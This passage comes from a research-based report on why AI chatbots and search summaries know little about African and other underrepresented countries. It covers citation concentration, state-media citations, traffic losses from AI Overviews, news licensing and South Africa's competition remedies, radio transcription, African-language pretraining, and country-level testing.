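In much of the world, AI search relies on a small group of outlets. Yang analysed 366,087 citations from conversations held between March and May 2025 on AI Search Arena, a website where users compare two systems' answers. News sites received 9 per cent of the citations. The twenty most-cited outlets received 67.3 per cent of the news citations in OpenAI's models, 31.9 per cent in Google's and 28.5 per cent in Perplexity's. Reuters received 22.8 per cent of the news citations in OpenAI's models, and the Associated Press received 12.2 per cent.

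No African or Latin American outlet was in any of the three top-twenty lists. Much of this may reflect which countries the users came from and what they asked about, which was often technology, sport or entertainment. The heavy use of news agencies could still affect African news in particular, because African newspapers already buy much of their foreign coverage from agencies. A chatbot that cites both Reuters and an Accra newspaper that prints Reuters copy may give a reader the same account twice.

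In *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, Carragher and Carley (2026) compared citations with the outlets people visit. They compiled the owners of 9,761 news sites and calculated how concentrated the market was in 77 countries using the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared percentage shares. The invented Peruvian system above would score 50² + 5 × 10² = 3,000, and dividing 10,000 by this gives the same effective number of 3.3.

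The study covered seven AI systems, with data on five coming from a commercial database of citations. For those five, citations were more concentrated than web traffic in most countries. The typical ratio of citation concentration to traffic concentration ranged from 1.23 for Grok to 2.08 for Gemini. Google's AI Overviews had a ratio of 1.57. At that ratio, if traffic were spread across the equivalent of ten equally popular outlets, citations would be spread across the equivalent of about six. The outlets cited by different systems also overlapped more than the outlets' popularity would explain, perhaps because the systems use similar indexes or similar rules for trusted sites.

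Some extra concentration is probably unavoidable, because an answer has room for only a few sources. The commercial database also relies mainly on English questions and gives the United States extra weight. Carragher and Carley say their findings on AI are best read as hypotheses for later studies to test.

### State-controlled outlets in search results

State-controlled media can affect answers through training data and can also appear directly in search results. Carragher and Carley examined 2,961 citations to outlets in users' own countries, given when users in 16 countries asked questions in their national language. The systems cited state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with the same share of traffic. When users asked in English instead, state-controlled outlets' share of citations fell from 16.7 to 6.0 per cent.

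The ratio of 1.65 arises because the systems cited large commercial outlets less often than their traffic would predict. They cited state-controlled outlets almost exactly in proportion to their traffic (1.01 times), but cited the matched commercial outlets at only 0.61 times theirs, and 1.01 divided by 0.61 is about 1.65. Paywalls and blocked crawlers could produce this pattern even if no system favoured governments, since state media are usually free to read. Carragher and Carley did not test that explanation.

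China and Russia also account for 391 of the 426 citations to state-controlled outlets in the ten countries for which the paper gives separate figures. Romania's result is based on four such citations and Ukraine's on one. When each country counted equally, the preference was not statistically significant, and it did not appear in the larger database of mainly English questions.

None of those ten countries is African. The mechanism could matter where a state news agency is one of the few sites that publish regularly, as in the Central African Republic, because a chatbot searching for local news would have little else to cite. It could matter less in Hausa or Swahili, because foreign public broadcasters publish much of the professionally edited news in those languages. Testing this would require asking several hundred questions in languages such as Amharic, Hausa and Kinyarwanda, from the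 countries where people speak them, and recording which independent reports were online at the time.

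## Ways to improve what models know, and the evidence for each

Proposals for improving what models know about underrepresented countries range from paying newsrooms to making AI companies disclose their training data. Researchers have measured how added training text and web search affect models' answers. They have not done this for payments, transcription or disclosure, where they have measured at most an earlier step, such as how many visits a site loses or which publishers get the money.

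### Whether AI answers lead to less reporting

Publishers fear that AI will weaken the reporting it depends on. A reader who gets an answer from a chatbot or a search summary may not visit the news site. The site then earns less, employs fewer reporters and publishes less, so later models have less news to learn from.

The best evidence on lost visits comes from Wikipedia. In May 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews, summaries that appear above the search results, to all American users. Users in Germany and France did not get them by default that year. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, compared search visits to half a million English Wikipedia articles with visits to the German versions of the same articles. After the change, average monthly visits per article fell from 4,222.1 to 3,559.1 in English and from 624.5 to 556.8 in German.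 The estimated effect is the English change relative to the German one:

(3,559.1 / 4,222.1) / (556.8 / 624.5) − 1 = −0.0545

AI Overviews reduced English Wikipedia's search visits by about 5.5 per cent. The total fall was about 16 per cent, but most of that drop also occurred on German Wikipedia and so probably had other causes. A comparison with French Wikipedia gave 4.8 per cent. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) gives 15 per cent, a figure from an earlier version of the study. The effect on American readers was probably larger than 5.5 per cent, since only about 40 per cent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States.

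News sites may lose more or less traffic than Wikipedia. Leading South African sites lost about a fifth of their daily page views in the year to May 2026, according to Davis, but nobody has established how much of the drop AI caused. Chatbots send few readers to news sites. From January to May 2025, people visited popular chatbots 256 million times, and those chatbots sent just under two million visits to 222 South African news sites.

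The evidence that lost visits reduce income is mostly anecdotal. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* cites the music site Stereogum, which blamed the summaries for a 70 per cent fall in its advertising revenue, and a travel blog that closed after its traffic fell by 90 per cent. In much of Africa the link between visits and income may be weaker, because advertising comes largely from governments and big companies, and a community radio station earns little from web visits.

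Lost income leads to fewer reporters, at least when the loss is as large as that studied by Sabet and Abbott after US aid ended. But Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, found no cut in newsroom hiring as AI spread, and editorial roles made up a growing share of publishers' job advertisements. They studied large publishers, mainly before AI Overviews, so their result may not hold for small newsrooms or later years.

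The evidence that less reporting leads to less knowledge, the last step in the loop, comes from experiments by Kandpal and colleagues and others on how a model's knowledge of a fact relates to the number of documents that state it. The loop is plausible, but no study has traced it from a lost visit to a worse answer in any country.

Blocking AI crawlers may not protect publishers from losing visits. Zhao and Berman found that large publishers' weekly visits fell by about 7 per cent within six weeks of blocking. Visits by a panel of American households fell similarly, though that estimate was less precise, so the drop was probably not just lost crawler traffic. Zhao and Berman suggest that people visited the publishers less because they saw their names less often in chatbots' answers.

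### Who gets paid for news

Licensing deals could replace some of the lost income, but most of the money goes to large publishers in rich countries. The largest reported deal, between OpenAI and News Corp, is worth more than $250 million over five years, according to *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026), a list of more than 40 deals from the public relations firm Everything-PR. That would pay for about 1,250 community stations for five years, at the $40,000 a year that kept one in Mozambique staffed. The list also includes an April 2026 deal between Google and the Brazilian newspaper *Folha de S.Paulo*.

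*Folha* is one of Brazil's biggest papers. OpenAI appears to sign one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher, according to the Reuters Institute's *When it comes to AI companies*. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) describes local newspapers, regional broadcasters and publishers in languages other than English as effectively absent from the licensing market. Publishers with deals at first got more clicks from AI answers than those without, but that advantage had almost disappeared by the end of 2025.

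South Africa has tried to get money for its publishers through competition law. Its Competition Commission spent two years investigating how search engines, social media and AI companies affect the news business, and published its final report in November 2025. *Five key takeaways from the Competition Commission report into Big Tech* (Bird, 2025) quotes the Commission's finding that AI companies have "little interest" in deals with South African publishers. South African news is probably a very small part of their training data, so no single publisher has much to bargain with. The Commission recommended an exemption from competition law that would let publishers negotiate together.

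Most of the money came from Google, which agreed to provide R688 million (about $40 million) over five years. Markovitz (2025), in *A Pragmatic Win, Not a Structural Fix*, lists these parts:

| Purpose | Recipients | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for articles in Google News Showcase | National publishers and the public broadcaster | R355 million |
| AI innovation fund | Mainstream media | R135 million |
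| Digital News Transformation Fund | Small and community media | R114 million |
| Matching grants | Small and community media | R38 million |
| Training | The whole industry | R11.6 million |

National and mainstream media get at least 71 per cent of the settlement, and small and community media get about 22 per cent. Google had promised the R114 million before the settlement. The settlement averages R138 million a year, while the inquiry had earlier estimated that Google gained R300 million to R400 million a year more from South African news than publishers gained from Google (Press Council, *Commission seeks ‘win-win solutions’ for news market*, 2025). Google rejected the inquiry's calculations as inaccurate in *A sustainable future for South African news requires innovation and collaboration*.

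None of this pays for training data. AI companies must offer South African publishers the same opt-outs they offer in the European Union, along with training in how to use them, but Markovitz notes that the remedies include no licensing or compensation system. The Commission had earlier suggested a levy of 5 to 10 per cent on the platforms if negotiations failed, but it dropped the idea. Markovitz attributes this partly to American threats of retaliation against digital taxes.

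Elon Musk's companies X and xAI appealed against their remedies and settled in November 2026. *X talks its way out of tougher CompCom remedies* (Mawson, 2026) reports that X will run workshops and help publishers earn money on its platform for two years instead of three, and that xAI will voluntarily teach publishers how to control access to their content. Neither company will pay publishers a fixed sum. The inquiry had identified four South African publishers that earned money from X's revenue-sharing programme, a combined $914.25. The Commission has defended the agreement (*Competition Commission defends X media deal*, The Herald, 2026).

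Australia's experience suggests that such payments can also stop. Its bargaining code led Google and Meta to sign contracts with publishers, but Meta later withdrew and Google renewed only some of its contracts, according to UTS (2026). An American trade group has objected that a newer Australian scheme could breach the two countries' trade agreement.

Paying a publisher for existing articles also does not oblige it to report more. Brookings recommends licence fees set by law, and rules that guarantee a place for local media. If the aim is to improve what models know, fees could depend partly on how many reporters an outlet employs outside the capital. Governments would need to keep ministers from choosing the recipients, since a fund that pays mostly state outlets would add more state-controlled text.

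### Putting radio and old newspapers into text

Transcription could recover some of the news that exists only as speech. If each of Chad's 60 or so radio stations broadcast half an hour of its own news a day at 150 words a minute, the transcripts would come to nearly 100 million words a year, or about 800,000 reports of 120 words each. Many bulletins would repeat one another, but even a tenth of that total would be a large addition for Chad.

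Accuracy is the main technical problem. A report of the Bambari flood needs the right place, death toll and name for the official in charge. If the software gets each detail right 80 per cent of the time, and its mistakes are independent, all three will be right in only 51 per cent of reports (0.8³). At 95 per cent per detail, the figure is 86 per cent. Names of people and villages are probably the hardest words, because they rarely appear in the software's training data. Speakers also switch languages mid-sentence, a difficulty that TechCabal's *Africa’s AI ambitions stunted by data scarcity* mentions in Nigeria.

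New collections of recorded speech should improve transcription software. CLEAR Global's *Lessons from advancing African language AI* lists African Next Voices, Mozilla's Common Voice and several other efforts. Such recordings train software on how people pronounce Hausa or Kikuyu, but they need not include any news. For a model to learn about Bambari, someone would still have to transcribe Bambari's broadcasts with the software and publish the transcripts.

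Broadcasters may also want payment. The Carnegie Endowment reports that South Africa's public broadcaster told researchers who asked to use its local-language material that they would need a licence first, because others could use the resulting systems commercially. Listeners may have objections too. Someone who rang Radio Linga to complain about a drain agreed to be heard by the neighbours, and may not want a company to train on a permanent, searchable transcript of the call.

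Open licences were meant to make material widely available, but *Whose Words, Whose Rights?*, from the Kenyan research centre CIPIT, argues that they often fail to prevent exploitation once data leave the community they came from. Infojustice's *The NOODL license* (2025) describes an attempt to write licence terms specifically for African datasets. In *Copyright Compliance and Licensing Patterns in African NLP Datasets*, Gordon and Madekufamba reviewed 249 projects and found that most datasets lacked clear copyright and licence information. Developers might leave such data out as a precaution or carelessly use them without permission.

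Digitising newspaper archives doesn't require speech recognition, though scanning introduces errors too. YouTube has agreed to help South Africa's public broadcaster digitise its archive, according to Bizcommunity's *MDPMI report released; Google commits R688m to SA media*. In Nigeria, the data-journalism system Nubia works with the newspaper archive Archivi.ng and the newspapers *Daily Trust* and *Business Day*, according to its co-founder Alawode in *Building AI for African data journalism means solving problems*. Archives can fill gaps in history but not in current news, and a newspaper printed under military rule may repeat the government's version of events.

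Nobody seems to have tested whether transcripts change what chatbots answer, but the test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could recruit 40 stations and publish transcripts for 20 of them, chosen at random. A few months later, they could ask chatbots with web search about events each station had covered. If the answers were no better for the 20 stations with transcripts, search engines were probably not finding or using the pages.

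### Training on more African text

Buzaaba, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Lugha-Llama*, continued the pretraining of Llama-3.1-8B, whose original training text was 92 per cent English. They used 10 billion tokens from WURA, a collection of cleaned web pages in 16 African languages, English, French, Arabic and Portuguese. They gave rare languages a larger share of the training text than those languages have in WURA, and repeated text in them up to four times.

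Two further versions replaced 40 per cent of this text, one with English educational pages and the other with pages about mathematics. The table shows average scores across African languages, in per cent.

| Model | School and professional exams | Mathematics | Whether one sentence follows from another | Questions from AfriQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 30.0 | 4.5 | 34.6 | 20.1 |
| WURA only | 33.2 | 5.1 | 38.0 | 34.2 |
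| WURA and educational pages | 34.3 | 5.0 | 37.9 | 30.3 |
| WURA and mathematics pages | 33.0 | 5.9 | 38.1 | 37.7 |

After correcting for guesses among the exam's four options, the best version answered roughly one question in eight correctly, an improvement from one in fifteen but still a low score.

Most of the improvement seems to be in language skill. The version trained only on WURA gained about 4.8 points on the exam in the 11 tested languages included in its training, and lost 0.6 points in the five that were not. The exam is also translated from an American one, so a model can do well on it without learning anything about Africa, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another requires hardly any factual knowledge.

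AfriQA's questions were written for African languages, so it seems to be better evidence of added knowledge, but the version with the mathematics pages scored highest on it despite having 40 per cent less text from WURA. Those pages presumably did not teach the model African history, so some of the gain must come from a better command of the languages or of question answering in general.

In a second experiment, the researchers used GPT-4o to translate English educational pages into Swahili, and trained models on one billion tokens. The Swahili exam score was 41.0 per cent with ordinary Swahili web text, 42.6 when 40 per cent of the text was English educational pages, and 46.0 when those pages were translated into Swahili. The exam had about 500 questions, so chance could explain part of these differences. Machine translation may still be a quick way to reduce the language effect, but it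 adds no information about Tanzania that was not already in English.

Each full training run took 355 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost about $1,000 at an assumed $3 an hour. Good text is harder to get than computing time. In *AfriqueLLM*, Yu, Xu and colleagues trained several newer base models further on 26 billion tokens in 20 African languages. They cite the narrow range of subjects in such text as one reason that gains on harder tasks are often small.

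Adding African-language text also doesn't necessarily add African journalism. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) describes a 12.3-gigabyte collection that draws partly on the BBC and Voice of America. The collection is useful for teaching models Amharic or Hausa, but the reporting from these foreign broadcasters still reflects what they chose to cover.

Continued training can add facts under the right conditions. The larger model that Lee and colleagues tested learned facts from new documents best when it trained on blog posts, textbook passages and question-and-answer pages based on those documents. Developers could rewrite local news reports in the same way. This might help with a well-documented election in Ghana, but rewriting one short report in ten forms would repeat any error in it ten times. The Nigeria-adapted models scored low on official statistics, so developers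 should test for facts separately. To do this properly, they would ask the model about facts from the added documents, in English and in the local language, before and after training.

### Better sources for search

National statistics are a good place to start, because someone has already collected them. When a figure appears only in a PDF table, a statistical office could also publish it on a web page, in a sentence that names the country, year and source. It could also offer the table in a format that software can query. The World Bank test by Moayeri and colleagues is strong evidence that search works for figures that are easy to find.

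This approach may not work as well elsewhere. The United States publishes detailed figures for its counties, yet models with search got most of the numerical questions in *LocalBench* wrong. The most direct test for Nigeria would be to give models the tables from the 2024 health survey and repeat the questions by Afolabi and colleagues. If the scores rose to match those for Britain, that would show that the problem was access to the data.

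Search can also return international sources instead of national ones. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, describes a reporter who used a Nigerian tool called MyAIFactChecker to look for data on children out of school in Nigeria, and got sources from the World Bank. Those may be adequate for a national total, but the World Bank is unlikely to have a figure for each school district. Official tables have weaknesses too, since a system that relies on Nigeria's 2006 census will give a count that is twenty years old.

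For news, the main proposal is to rank domestic outlets higher. The South African inquiry found that Google's search favours large foreign outlets over local and vernacular ones, but it did not order Google to change its ranking. Markovitz argues that such an order would have led to litigation that a national regulator could not easily win. Google will instead offer Preferred Sources, which lets users choose favourite sites for the "Top Stories" section of its results, according to its *Targeted investments to support the South African news industry*. The feature will benefit people who already follow a local paper most, and may do little for someone who asks a chatbot about Limpopo and knows no local outlet.

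AI companies could act without a regulator. For example, a chatbot that cites five sources could reserve two places for outlets based in the country the question is about. For South Africa, it would have many to choose from. For the Central African Republic, it might fill both places with the state news agency and a page that copies it. The answer would then draw more on domestic sources, but it would also be more favourable to the government.

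A safer rule would prefer domestic sources only when they are independent of one another, and would label state-controlled outlets. South Africa already limits several of its remedies to outlets that belong to a press council or broadcasting complaints body, where the public can complain about errors. Companies could also use membership to rank sources, but this would exclude good small stations that have not joined and would fail wherever the government controls the council. A higher share of domestic sources does not by itself make an answer more accurate, so before adopting any such rule, a company should compare answers with and without it and have local journalists check them.

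### Disclosure and testing by country

Outsiders can audit open corpora such as FineWeb, but not the ones used to train the leading commercial models. Brookings calls for AI companies to be required to disclose how they use news and what they pay for it, mainly so that publishers can negotiate. A committee of Britain's House of Lords observed that rights-holders often cannot tell whether a company has used their work.

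For knowledge of underrepresented countries, counts of news text by country would be more useful than a list of outlets. A developer could report how many tokens of news it used about each country, with the share from domestic outlets, the share from state-controlled media and the years covered. It would not have to publish any articles, but it would have to classify each page by the country it is about. Web addresses don't show this, so the counts would contain errors. Totals by country would reveal much less than a list of sources, though developers may still object that they reveal trade secrets.

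Disclosing training data would let researchers check whether a model gives worse answers about countries with less news in its corpus, which they can now do only for open models. Disclosure alone would not change the model's answers.

Testing by country can begin without any disclosure, but it needs enough questions. To detect a gap of size d between two countries reliably, a test needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²

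questions for each country, where p is the average accuracy. This gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5 per cent significance level. For an accuracy of 50 per cent and a gap of 10 points, n is 392. Covering all 54 African countries would take about 21,000 questions, roughly three times as many as in the continental test by Afolabi and colleagues.

The questions should also come from many sources, so that one missing report does not decide the result, and should include events that only local outlets covered. Part of the test would have to stay private, because developers could otherwise train on the answers and raise the score without improving anything else. People in each country would need to write many of the questions, and paying them would probably cost far more than running the models.

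### Cost, speed and evidence

The times and most of the costs in this table are rough judgements.

| Proposal | Cost | Earliest effect on answers | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments for news | Tens of millions of dollars in one country | Years | Money reaches publishers, but its effect on reporting and on models is unmeasured |
| Radio transcripts | Moderate, mostly for checking and permissions | Months, through search | No test of chatbots' answers |
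| Newspaper archives | Moderate | The next round of training | No test of models' answers |
| Continued pretraining | About $1,000 of computing for a small model, plus the text | Weeks | Good for language skill, weak for African facts |
| Accessible official tables | Low | Weeks or months, through search | Good for World Bank figures, untested for African national surveys |
| Ranking that favours domestic outlets | Low for a search company | Immediately | Untested |
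| Disclosure and country tests | Low to moderate | None directly | Audits and tests can identify gaps, but have not been shown to close them |

Making official tables accessible looks like the best first investment, because it is cheap, quick and close to a method that researchers have shown to work. It would not help models learn about events that the tables leave out. The cheapest way to teach models about the drain in Bambari is probably to transcribe Radio Linga's coverage, because the station has already paid for the reporting.
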